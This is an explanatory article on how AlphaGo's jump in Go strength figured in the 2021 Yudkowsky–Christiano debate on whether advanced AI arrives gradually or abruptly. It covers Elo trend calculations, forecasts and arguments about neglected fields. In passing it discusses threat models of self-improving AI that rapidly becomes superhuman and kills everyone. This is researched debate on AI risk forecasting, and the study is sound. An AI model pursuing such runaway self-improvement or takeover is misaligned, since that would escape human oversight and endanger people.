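# AlphaGo as evidence in the 2021 Yudkowsky–Christiano debate on takeoff speeds

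## AlphaGo, takeoff speeds and the 2021 conversations

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, developed by DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. Two years later DeepMind had a version that learned the game without human examples. In a series of online chats in September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued about whether such AI will arrive gradually or abruptly. AlphaGo was one of the few examples that both men discussed and interpreted differently.

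Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and by late 2021 worked at the Alignment Research Center, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him that December. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to act in line with human interests.

### The disagreement over takeoff

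AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. The labels "slow" and "fast" can mislead because writers use them for different timescales. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff takes only a few years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

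Yudkowsky had already debated takeoff speeds in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog they then shared. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected AI to change the world much as industry had, through many inventions by many people over decades. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design would become vastly superhuman within hours or at most a few years, a process he called "foom".

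Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), describes Christiano as having taken over the gradualist side from Hanson. But Alexander also reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance and disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as the claim that AI must be a messy assembly of many parts. Evidence against Hanson's position may therefore not count against Christiano's, though Yudkowsky sometimes treats the two as one position.

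*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), a post on Christiano's blog, turned the gradual view into a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling will precede a two-year one. The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins, because otherwise the prediction would be trivially true in a growing economy, where any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year period in which it at least doubles. World output now grows just under 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent. Christiano was therefore predicting that growth will pass through something like 19 percent a year on its way to 100 percent.

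He argues that before anyone can build an incredibly capable AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one. He also argues that the slightly worse one would already transform the economy, giving growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both claims are true, people will see the transformation under way before the most dangerous systems exist, and will have some time to test weaker systems and involve governments.

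Yudkowsky accepted a version of the argument's first step but rejected the second. He wrote that a forerunner with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect. For example, nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone, with no four-year doubling before then. One reason was that regulation and slow adoption keep half-capable AI out of most of the economy. An AI that could design a vaccine in an hour would change little if approval took years. The other reason was that he thought self-improving AI would have a threshold, as a nuclear pile does. Raising a pile's neutron multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 is a tiny engineering change, but it makes the reaction grow without limit instead of dying away.

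He brought AlphaGo into his argument at this point. He wrote that it contained very little new AI technology and yet broke the trend in Go performance.

### The Go programs

Go is hard for computers because the number of possible continuations grows so fast. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. A program cannot examine every continuation, so it has to consider fewer moves in each position and search fewer turns ahead.

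AlphaGo combines two neural networks with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position, so the program can concentrate on the likely ones. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the program need not play every line to the end. The search plays out thousands of imagined continuations. At each step it chooses the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus steers the search towards likely moves early on and shrinks as a move is tried more often. When the search reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. When the search ends, the program plays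 the move it has tried most often.

DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human expert's move 57 percent of the time; other groups had reached at most 44.4 percent. The team then improved a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and used that copy's games to train the value network. Most of these parts had forerunners. The strongest earlier programs already ran Monte Carlo tree search and used learned predictions of expert moves to guide it, though with much shallower models. Silver and colleagues found that small gains in prediction accuracy produced large gains in playing strength. AlphaGo therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that modest technical steps can add up to a large step in results.

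AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 on 5–9 October 2015. DeepMind held the news back until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper. The same day, Huang, one of the paper's lead authors, told an online discussion group that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, in March. A later version of the program beat Lee 4–1 in Seoul.

| Program | Date | Result | What it learned from |
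|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online | Self-play, with human data and hand-made features |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 (paper) | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | Self-play alone |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 (paper) | One method for chess, shogi and Go | Self-play alone |

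AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a single network that replaces both earlier ones and starts from random play. The program runs a tree search for every move in its practice games, and the search usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next round of searching stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. Yudkowsky remarked at the time that this resembled Christiano's idea of "capability amplification". After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After 72 hours it won the hundred-game match, running on 4 of Google's specialised chips where AlphaGo Lee had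 used 48.

AlphaZero is a separate program from AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced it as a similar but fully generic program. In the 2021 transcripts, however, "AlphaZero" often means AlphaGo Zero when the subject is Go. Christiano began by objecting to Yudkowsky's view of "AlphaZero" and within half an hour was writing "AGZ", short for AlphaGo Zero, about the same events. A week later he credited "AlphaZero" with further progress in Go and linked to the AlphaGo Zero paper as evidence.

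### Elo ratings, dan ranks and stones

To say how large a jump was, the two men needed a scale. The Elo system gives each player a number such that the difference between two numbers, *d*, fixes the stronger player's expected score:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score is 50 percent against an equally rated opponent, about 79 percent against one rated 230 points lower, and about 93 percent against one rated 460 points lower. Only rating differences have meaning, and actual results can contradict the formula. In an internal DeepMind tournament, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 after a longer training run of 40 days, and AlphaGo Master was rated 4,858. The gap of 327 points implies a score of about 87 percent for AlphaGo Zero. As a rough check, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games in a separate match with far more thinking time.

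Go players have an older scale. Amateurs climb through the kyu grades, which count down to 1, and then through the dan grades, which count up from 1. When players of different rank meet, the weaker one traditionally starts with extra stones on the board, about one for each rank between them. Professionals have a separate dan scale with much smaller steps, and a professional dan rank is far higher than the amateur rank of the same number. Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, was ranked amateur 2 dan, which made it much weaker than Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan.

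DeepMind equated one amateur dan with roughly 230 Elo points. Christiano counted progress in "stones", and Yudkowsky objected that handicaps might put the top professionals closer together than Elo does. Christiano replied that he meant a fixed Elo gap, equal to one handicap stone among amateurs, though he did not entirely believe DeepMind's conversion. A stone in their debate is therefore a unit of Elo, and a lead of several stones over a champion does not imply that a program could give the champion that many handicap stones.

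### How AlphaGo entered the argument

Yudkowsky had been using Go as an argument against gradualism for years. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the new program as evidence against Hanson. Yudkowsky recalled that Hanson had doubted that an AI's basic design, or "architecture", matters much compared with accumulated knowledge and the specialised components that a whole economy of firms would supply. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human Go knowledge, yet it was stronger than its predecessor and simpler in design, and a single laboratory had built it. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself.

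DeepMind's measurements give some support to the point about architecture. When the team trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. But these results only cover design within one game, and Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate all its own experience. Hanson replied that a single capable system built around one simple tool is weak evidence about what broadly capable systems will need. Christiano's essay, published four months later, does not depend on Hanson's view of architecture.

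In the same post, Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

The 2021 exchange began on 14 September. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had been debating Yudkowsky on related questions, had asked him to respond to "Takeoff Speeds", and that afternoon and evening Yudkowsky typed out a running commentary on the essay. Near the end he wrote that the sort of person whom it persuades is the sort whom Hanson persuaded in 2008, and who then "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". (GPT-3 was OpenAI's language model of 2020, and AlphaFold 2 was DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.)

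Christiano joined at 10:15 that night, and the two talked until after midnight. Yudkowsky added a written follow-up on 15 September. They resumed on 20 and 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, and MIRI dates a last round, on predictions and human intelligence, to between 19 October and 27 November. MIRI (2021) published the 14 September discussion on its blog on 22 November. Bensinger edited the series, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, which MIRI deliberately left close to its raw state. Much of it was typed quickly by people thinking aloud, so a stray phrase deserves less weight than a sentence in a finished essay.

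Christiano's first substantive complaint was that Yudkowsky was "significantly overestimating how large a discontinuity/trend break AlphaZero is". He then objected to the word "flatfooted", arguing that anyone who says events caught other people out must have a prediction of his own to compare with theirs. This is a fair demand, given Yudkowsky's 2017 admission that AlphaGo had surprised him too, in the direction away from Hanson's position. AlphaGo counts against Christiano only if Christiano's view made it less likely than Yudkowsky's did.

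When Yudkowsky wondered what a graph of progress in Go would look like for the AlphaGo years, Christiano answered that it would look "completely fine". He said he would plot Elo against time or research spending, and allow for the change from a single programmer to a large team at DeepMind. He conceded that he didn't know the history in much detail, so his answer was closer to a prediction about what the records would show. On 21 September he returned with the records, and later that day he raised his estimate of the jump.

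## How far AlphaGo departed from the trend and from expectations

One can measure a jump like AlphaGo's against an extension of the past trend or against what informed people had expected. The results can differ, since people may never have looked at the trend. Christiano argued mostly about the trend, while Yudkowsky cared more about the surprise and doubted that people can learn much from trend lines drawn afterwards.

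Departures from a trend are usually measured in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement, which takes some judgement about how to extrapolate the past trend. By this measure, single advances worth more than about ten years of progress are rare. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases.

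On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that Elo gained per year was a workable measure for Go, though both distrusted the scale far above human level. Christiano guessed that night that AlphaGo's jump was "more like a few years", and he raised his estimate each time he looked at the numbers.

### Christiano's calculation

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 20 September, and Christiano posted his figures the next morning. He estimated that programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and he put the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 amateur dan. He read DeepMind's ratings as showing that the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui was 4 to 5 stones stronger than those programs. He allowed four years for that gain and attributed one of the stones to extra computing power during play. By his figures, this version was almost exactly on trend.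 Christiano also thought it was already within one or two stones of the best humans, so he did not consider a program passing them a large discontinuity.

He added that this understated the jump, because the first AlphaGo was a prototype still improving fast. The 2017 system, AlphaGo Zero, gained about 8 more stones, for a total of 12 or 13 in five years, compared with 5 on the old trend. Christiano put the excess at 7 to 10 stones, attributed about 3 of them to computing power, and called the result six years ahead of schedule. He then lowered that to five years because he thought DeepMind's rating method exaggerated the margin.

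Two and a half hours later he redid the sum in Elo. DeepMind's ratings put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the 2012 program, and he now took the old rate of progress to be about 200 points a year:

$$\frac{3200}{200} = 16 \text{ years of progress}, \qquad 16 - 5 = 11 \text{ years ahead}$$

He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play and some more for inflated ratings, which left 7 to 9 years. In a later addition to the same message, he wrote that his best guess was probably 10 years and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". He did not explain why he went back up to 10, when the hardware discount alone should have brought 11 down to 9.

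No new facts about Go emerged between Christiano's two estimates. At DeepMind's conversion rate of 230 Elo per stone, 3,200 Elo is about 14 stones, slightly more than his earlier total. A trend of 200 Elo a year is also slower than one stone a year, so the same gain represents more years of progress. At 230 Elo a year, AlphaGo Zero is 9 years ahead instead of 11, before any discounts. Christiano also deducted less for computing power the second time. Reasonable choices about the same data therefore give anything from 5 to 11 years, so "about ten" is more precise than the method allows.

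### Checking the inputs

The rate of one stone a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a MIRI technical report that found mostly incremental improvement, fairly smooth on the scale of years. AI Impacts summarises the report's Go result as about one stone a year for three decades. The report dates from 2013, so the last two years of Christiano's "1980 until 2015" must rest on something else.

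The early data on the strength of Go programs are weak, so a straight trend line through three decades of Go rests partly on guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading Go programs of the period and considered the early data poor. Programs seldom entered human tournaments before they began to play on KGS, an online Go server, so they had no proper ratings.

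Grace found that in the six fields she studied, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. The old trend therefore already included a good deal of hardware progress. Any discount to AlphaGo's lead for hardware should cover only computing power beyond the usual growth, because subtracting all of it would count the usual growth twice.

DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero gives ratings for four versions of the program, so one can apply Christiano's second method to each. If AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is 3,200 points above the 2012 level, that level is about 1,985.

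| Program | DeepMind's rating | Points above 2012 level | Years of progress at 200 a year | Calendar years since 2012 | Years ahead, before discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 | 1,159 | 5.8 | 3 | about 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,739 | 1,754 | 8.8 | 4 | about 5 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | 4,858 | 2,873 | 14.4 | 5 | about 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 5,185 | 3,200 | 16.0 | 5 | 11 |

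The ratings roughly match Christiano's estimates in stones. AlphaGo Fan is 5 stones above the 2012 level, compared with his estimate of 4 to 5, and AlphaGo Zero is nearly 9 stones above AlphaGo Fan, compared with his estimate of about 8. But AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, was only about three years ahead of the trend, and most of the lead appeared after programs had passed the best humans. The lead also built up over several versions in two years. The largest step in the table, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, equals between five and six years of earlier progress. Whether Go belongs among AI Impacts' rare ten-year cases therefore depends on whether the whole series counts as one advance.

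In its review of arguments for discontinuity, AI Impacts mentioned a claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system, but wrote that it had not investigated the claim. It added that one such discontinuity, among the many areas of AI research, would not make another much more likely.

The ratings at the top of the table are also the least reliable. Christiano said that self-play overstates Elo differences at that end of the scale. A likely reason is that a program trained against copies of itself becomes especially good at beating programs of its own kind. The final AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence for a gap that large, because a lead of 800 points already gives an expected score of 99 percent and would make a clean sweep unsurprising. If the true gap were 800, AlphaGo Zero's lead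 over the trend would shrink by about three years.

One can use the same figures to estimate when a program would have beaten the best human on trend. AlphaGo Lee won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, which by the Elo formula puts Lee roughly 240 points below it, at about 3,500, though five games are a very small sample. That rating agrees with Christiano's claim that AlphaGo Fan was within one or two stones of the best players. At 200 points a year, programs would have reached 3,500 around the end of 2019, nearly four years after AlphaGo's win in March 2016. Christiano first called DeepMind "slightly ahead of schedule" on this milestone, but later conceded that he had understated this part of the gap too.

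### The dispute over the measure

Yudkowsky was at first suspicious of measuring progress in handicap stones. He wrote that Elo was the obvious measure, and he worried that anyone who had gone back and recalculated everything in stones had searched in hindsight for a measure that made events look predictable. He asked what the history of chess would look like on a scale of pawn handicaps. The claim that Go programs improved by 8 more stones after AlphaGo astonished him, since he would not have been shocked to hear that even perfect play could not beat Lee Sedol at a nine-stone handicap. His own sense was that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap.

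Yudkowsky dropped his objection to measuring Go skill in stones once Christiano explained that by a stone he meant a fixed Elo gap. Christiano also said that the Go graph dated from 2014, so nobody could have drawn it to make AlphaGo look ordinary. The graph is from Grace's report, which came out in 2013.

That is a good answer to the charge of hindsight. It also seems unlikely that Christiano chose his method to hide the jump, since it led him to estimate a ten-year departure from trend. Yudkowsky's instinct about units still had some merit, because Christiano's estimate doubled when he switched to Elo.

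Yudkowsky also questioned whether the 2012 programs had earned their amateur dan ranks. He suspected that the claims might depend on narrow conditions such as fast games, which favor computers. Christiano did not respond to this point. If Yudkowsky was right, the 2012 programs were weaker than their ranks implied, and the jump was larger than Christiano's first calculation shows. The Elo version is less affected because its 3,200-point gap comes from DeepMind's ratings of the programs rather than their ranks. However, its figure of 200 points a year is based on a record that consists largely of ranks.

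Yudkowsky objected more generally that "trend lines permit anything". He said that if AI transformed the world abruptly and anyone survived, somebody would fit a curve to the data, including the last three years, and claim that everything had followed the trend. This is a fair complaint about curves fitted after the event, but it applies less to a rate of progress that Grace had published two years before AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

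### The chess comparison

Christiano had opened the conversation of 20 September by asking about chess, which has better records than Go. He asked whether Yudkowsky had a picture of chess engine quality over time, and whether neural networks had made a visible jump in it. Yudkowsky guessed that the slope rose a little for Deep Blue (the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997), then levelled off, then rose again for DeepMind's programs. He added that he had no strong opinion and did not remember anyone saying that chess had broken upwards. He also noted that DeepMind's work on chess had aimed at generality rather than raw strength.

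The next day Christiano posted the yearly ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association. He thought the last entry was the first to include an engine with neural-network evaluation. He wanted to see at least one more entry, after programmers had refined the technique, before judging. He said he didn't know the size of the effect either.

The published chess ratings show no obvious leap. AI Impacts puts the long-run gain in chess at around fifty Elo points a year over four decades. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives the top rating on the Swedish list as 3,529 at some point in 2019 and 3,558 in July 2020, a rise of 29 points. DeepMind put AlphaZero just under 3,500 in 2017. If the two scales are comparable, the top program on the Swedish list had caught up with AlphaZero within about two years. It is doubtful that they are, because the programs did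 not play in the same pool.

The clearest break that AI Impacts identifies in chess came in 2007, a decade before AlphaZero, and equaled a little over five years of progress. No one treated that jump as a turning point for AI, but a ten-year jump would be harder to dismiss.

### What people expected

Yudkowsky relied more on how the news had felt at the time. He said he did not remember the AI field announcing a year before AlphaGo that it would soon challenge the top professionals, and that one can always tell a story afterwards about how normal AlphaGo was.

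On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind published its AlphaGo paper, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that people sometimes asked him for signs that little time remained before advanced AI. He wrote that Deep Blue and robotic cars were not such signs, but said of AlphaGo, "This is." He quoted the paper's abstract, including the statement that the neural networks, with no search at all, played as well as the best earlier programs that relied on search. Part of his alarm may therefore have been about the method, which a graph of playing strength does not capture. In another post that year, he wrote that the fact that AlphaGo could exist at all was "still blowing my mind".

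In 2021 Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo Zero had shocked him less than the first AlphaGo because it had a precedent, although he allowed that it may have been the greater accomplishment. He added that relatively little of his surprise came from the win over Lee Sedol, and most from the news that the earlier version had beaten a "high-dan pro" whose name he had forgotten. The opponent was Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, so Yudkowsky remembered him as stronger than he was. Yudkowsky's ranking is nearly the reverse of the order in the ratings table, where the program that surprised him most is the closest to the trend. When Christiano doubted the size of the jump and Yudkowsky insisted on the shock, they were to some extent talking about different programs.

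Others had also expected to wait longer. Silver and colleagues described the win over Fan Hui as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Christiano dismissed this, saying DeepMind's marketing could always find an expert with a really bad forecast. But Bostrom had published a similar forecast in *Superintelligence* in 2014. He wrote that Go programs had been gaining about one dan a year and at this rate might beat the world champion in about a decade, which would be around 2024.

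Bostrom used almost the same rate of progress as Christiano but predicted a later date because he put the champion further above the programs. His forecast also extended the trend, so its failure mostly reflects the same trend break and should not count as separate evidence of surprise. It does show that a careful writer using the trend before the event expected the milestone about eight years later than it came, compared with about four years later on Christiano's figures, which were applied afterwards.

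After the Fan Hui result, AFP's *Game over?* (2016) reported that Lee Sedol had heard the program was strong and improving but was confident of winning "at least this time". Yudkowsky recalled in 2021 that superforecasters, people with a measured record of accuracy, had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee. He had not disagreed with them, though he grew nervous as the match approached and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet. He cited the forecast as the one time he had seen superforecasters fail.

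After MIRI published the log on 25 November 2021, a reader looked up the old forecasts. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, forecasters on the public site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65 percent chance of winning, a figure that had been fairly stable since early February. Those on Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64 percent. Going by those numbers, the crowd had picked the right winner, and Yudkowsky had been more surprised than the forecasters he was criticising.

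Yudkowsky replied that both sites were open to everyone, and that he remembered superforecasters saying something near 20 percent. He linked to one such comment, which he thought he might have read at the time. He added that he had bet his own money on the match and would be surprised if his memory were that bad. The reader accepted that he might have had a subset of forecasters in mind, and said that a fair number of people on Metaculus had said 20 percent, although more than 80 percent of forecasters there had gone higher. One comment cannot establish what superforecasters as a group believed, so Yudkowsky's claim about them remains unsupported.

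The forecasts from before DeepMind's announcement support Yudkowsky better. A reader cited a Metaculus question on computer Go whose estimate rose from about 20 percent to about 90 percent when the Fan Hui news came out. The reader cautioned that the question covered only 2016, and that a low figure for one year is compatible with thinking a breakthrough is close. A later comment argued that this was still the update that mattered, even if Yudkowsky had associated it with the wrong match. But the one-year limit is important. If the chance stayed at 20 percent every year, the odds of success within three years would be roughly even, while even odds within Bostrom's decade correspond to about 7 percent a year. So the Metaculus forecasters were surprised by the date, but they had not thought the event remote.

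People also took opposite lessons from the same games. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a reader discussion from March 2016, one commenter concluded that AI research seemed "more incremental and predictable than we thought". In 2021, Yudkowsky judged such claims by whether people had made them in advance. He asked Christiano whether he was on record as having argued, back then, that AlphaGo would win because it was predictably on trend. Such a prediction, he said, would be really impressive, and it would have persuaded him that the AI world was more regular than he had experienced it to be. Christiano said he would search his old comments for mentions of Go, and the conversation moved on to other forecasts.

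## Whether neglect explains the jump, and whether general AI would be different

By the end of 21 September Christiano had granted that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the old trend. He did not think this counted against him, because he had an explanation for jumps of that kind and a reason not to expect one on the way to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. His argument runs roughly as follows:

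1. Large gains come more easily where people have spent little than where they have spent a lot.
2. People had spent little on computer Go. Individual programmers set the records until DeepMind put a large team on the problem.
3. By the time anyone can build transformative AI, companies will have spent enormous sums on the technologies that lead to it.
4. A jump like AlphaGo's is therefore unlikely there.

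Christiano said that the claim about easy gains and the claim about future spending were separate predictions. Even if neglect fully explains what happened in Go, general AI could still arrive through some neglected technology. On 14 September he estimated spending on the relevant technologies at perhaps $1 billion a year, and he expected it to grow until the supply of skilled workers was the main limit. A newcomer would then face an industry that had invested trillions of dollars. He added that less than trillions would be enough to rule out a repeat of AlphaGo, because large labs "pull an AlphaGo" when they take over from individual programmers.

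### How much neglect explains

The claim that Go had been neglected is the easiest to accept. Christiano pointed out that one programmer had done most of the work on Zen, a leading Go program before AlphaGo, and that even the first AlphaGo took much more engineering than any earlier attempt. Yudkowsky did not dispute this.

But neither man worked out how much of the jump the extra effort explains. Christiano said a forecast would depend on exactly how progress responds to research spending, but he thought most reasonable formulas would give roughly the right answer. That seems too optimistic. Suppose playing strength rises by a fixed amount each time total effort doubles. An 11-year lead would then take roughly five times the effort if effort on Go had been doubling every five years (2.2 extra doublings), and about 2,000 times the effort if it had been doubling every year (11 extra doublings).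 DeepMind surely outspent a lone programmer many times over, so neglect plausibly explains the jump, but without spending figures it would explain a jump half or twice the size just as plausibly.

Other fields give a better test of whether having many researchers makes progress smooth. Christiano said that translation, self-driving cars and image recognition had been "a long slog", with big jumps mostly in areas where few people work. AlphaFold 2 fits this fairly well. Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind had about 20 deep-learning researchers on protein folding, compared with one to three on earlier teams. Christiano counted AlphaFold 2 as weak evidence against his view, and predicted that DeepMind's effort would turn out to be large compared with its rivals'.

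The transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-3, is harder for Christiano to explain by neglect. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translation, which Google already cared about. When Christiano checked the original paper during the conversation, he read it as showing that the design was equivalent to about 100 times more computing power for translating English to German, and about 10 times more for English to French. He had expected much less. He said he wanted to understand the comparison better and accepted that it was evidence against him, but he still predicted that such gains shrink as a field grows. Crowding is therefore at most a reason to expect fewer jumps, and Christiano himself presented it as a claim about what is typical.

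### Most of the ingredients, little of the result

Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as his example from AI of how a forerunner can have most of a later system's technology but little of its effect. Nearly all of AlphaGo's ingredients were old, if one counts matrix multiplication, the standard parts of neural networks and Google's chips among them. He wrote that anyone could name technical forerunners of AlphaGo, but that they would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go-playing strength.

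Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much technology an earlier system would share with a later one. His claim was about what the earlier system could do. He argued that if some AI can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another AI could have done it in a month, and it would have done so first.

The Go ratings do show intermediate steps of this sort. AlphaGo Fan was only about three years ahead of the trend, and AlphaGo Lee about five. But these steps came months apart and all belonged to one company. Christiano's view requires weaker systems to appear years before the strong ones and to belong to many groups, which did not happen in Go.

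Christiano agreed that AlphaGo contained little new technique but drew a different lesson. He said he mostly rejected it as an example of a clever idea unlocking progress, because DeepMind had plugged neural networks into existing Go algorithms in almost the most straightforward way. He would have been surprised if the plain version had failed but AlphaZero's version had worked and done something important.

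Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI system might start working only after somebody tells its builders about one missing trick. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he did not expect it at the leading edge, where people have already found the easy gains. His reply holds only if many people are working at the leading edge, so it depends on the claim about future spending.

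### The Wright Flyer and "secrets"

Yudkowsky disputed that claim in a note on 15 September. Other companies were investing billions in "Better Software", he wrote, but no other team of about 15 people with Google's hardware behind it was trying to build a system just like AlphaGo. Total spending in a broad field therefore does not show that anyone else is pursuing the approach that turns out to matter. He drew the same contrast between the Wright brothers' first aeroplane and all spending on travelling machines, and between the first atomic pile and all military research. Likewise, he argued, a trillion dollars might go into AI while the decisive prototype was built outside the main areas of investment.

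Later that day Yudkowsky restated the point using a term from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel calls things that people could find out but few yet know "secrets", and thinks innovators have to believe in them. On Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano's argument requires that general AI involve no secrets, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on computing for the key approach before anybody else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky did not call this impossible. He thought it described a few highly competitive industries such as chipmaking, though he noted that even there the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had a lead over its rivals. But he thought AI research in 2021 looked nothing like that, and he asked how Christiano could be confident that it would come to.

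Christiano answered on 21 September that innovations start small and turn into industries as they become important. The Wright Flyer, he argued, had to get much better before it mattered, and its early uselessness was closely related to why so few people were working on it. Cotra later said that the first flight was a leap in a measure almost nobody was trying to improve, such as height flown, but did not suddenly change the cost of travelling a mile, which a great many people were trying to improve.

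The atomic bomb fits this pattern less well, and Christiano called it the outer limit of what looked plausible to him. But he said that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that the United States accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending at the time. He also said that the project was only a couple of percent of munitions spending. That figure supports Yudkowsky's point that a small share of a large budget can produce what matters.

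In a later round, Carl Shulman, another researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, said he expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI began to improve its own hardware and software. But he argued that the record of past technology, including computer science, suggests that a massive leap from a single algorithm is very rare. A forecast that such a leap will come exactly when self-improvement gets going therefore requires what he called a "separate, additional miracle", and deserves a lower probability.

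The deduction is fair if the two events are independent, but Yudkowsky did not think they were. He expected the first system with some central ingredient of general intelligence to be the one that starts improving itself, so the leap would cause the acceleration and only one unlikely event would need explaining. Shulman did not think human evolution gave strong evidence for a single such ingredient, and he noted that AI had passed human competence in many areas over decades. A program that plays only Go provides little evidence about whether general intelligence has a central ingredient.

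### Where a field begins and ends

After the exchange came out, one reader objected that Christiano's theory depends on how one defines a "field". Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but flight was a fairly busy area if one includes balloons and airships. The reader wrote that after an abrupt takeoff, a defender of the theory could always say that AI was crowded but the particular technology behind the jump was not, so the theory would fit any outcome.

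Go shows how much the choice of field matters. Programs that play Go were a tiny field, where the theory allows a large jump. Software as a whole was an enormous field, but Go caused no jump in it, because better Go programs barely changed the total value of the world's software. Deep learning is between the two in size. Christiano predicted that he would someday say AlphaGo Zero was "not really above the deep learning trend if you run it backwards", and that Yudkowsky would object that nobody had been measuring that trend. Christiano's reply was that nobody measured it because until about two years earlier neural networks had been worse at Go than traditional methods, and the prize was too small to justify a big effort for a slight edge.

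In his answer to the reader, Christiano wrote that he would be surprised if a technology that few people were working on rapidly overtook the best existing one at something people care about a great deal, even something as broad as making money. He wrote that this does happen but accounts for a minority of progress. He argued that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small area nobody notices it until it pulls ahead, but in a big area people start investing well before then, often a significant fraction of what the old approach receives. An observer can therefore track the progress of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

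Christiano's rule gives the theory some content. It defines the field by the task, which in 2015 was playing Go well. Few people were paying for that, so the rule allowed a jump. AI that can do research or run companies would perform one of the most valuable tasks there is, so a jump should be rare. The rule leaves some difficulty, since people can spend money on a task without funding the design that ends up performing it.

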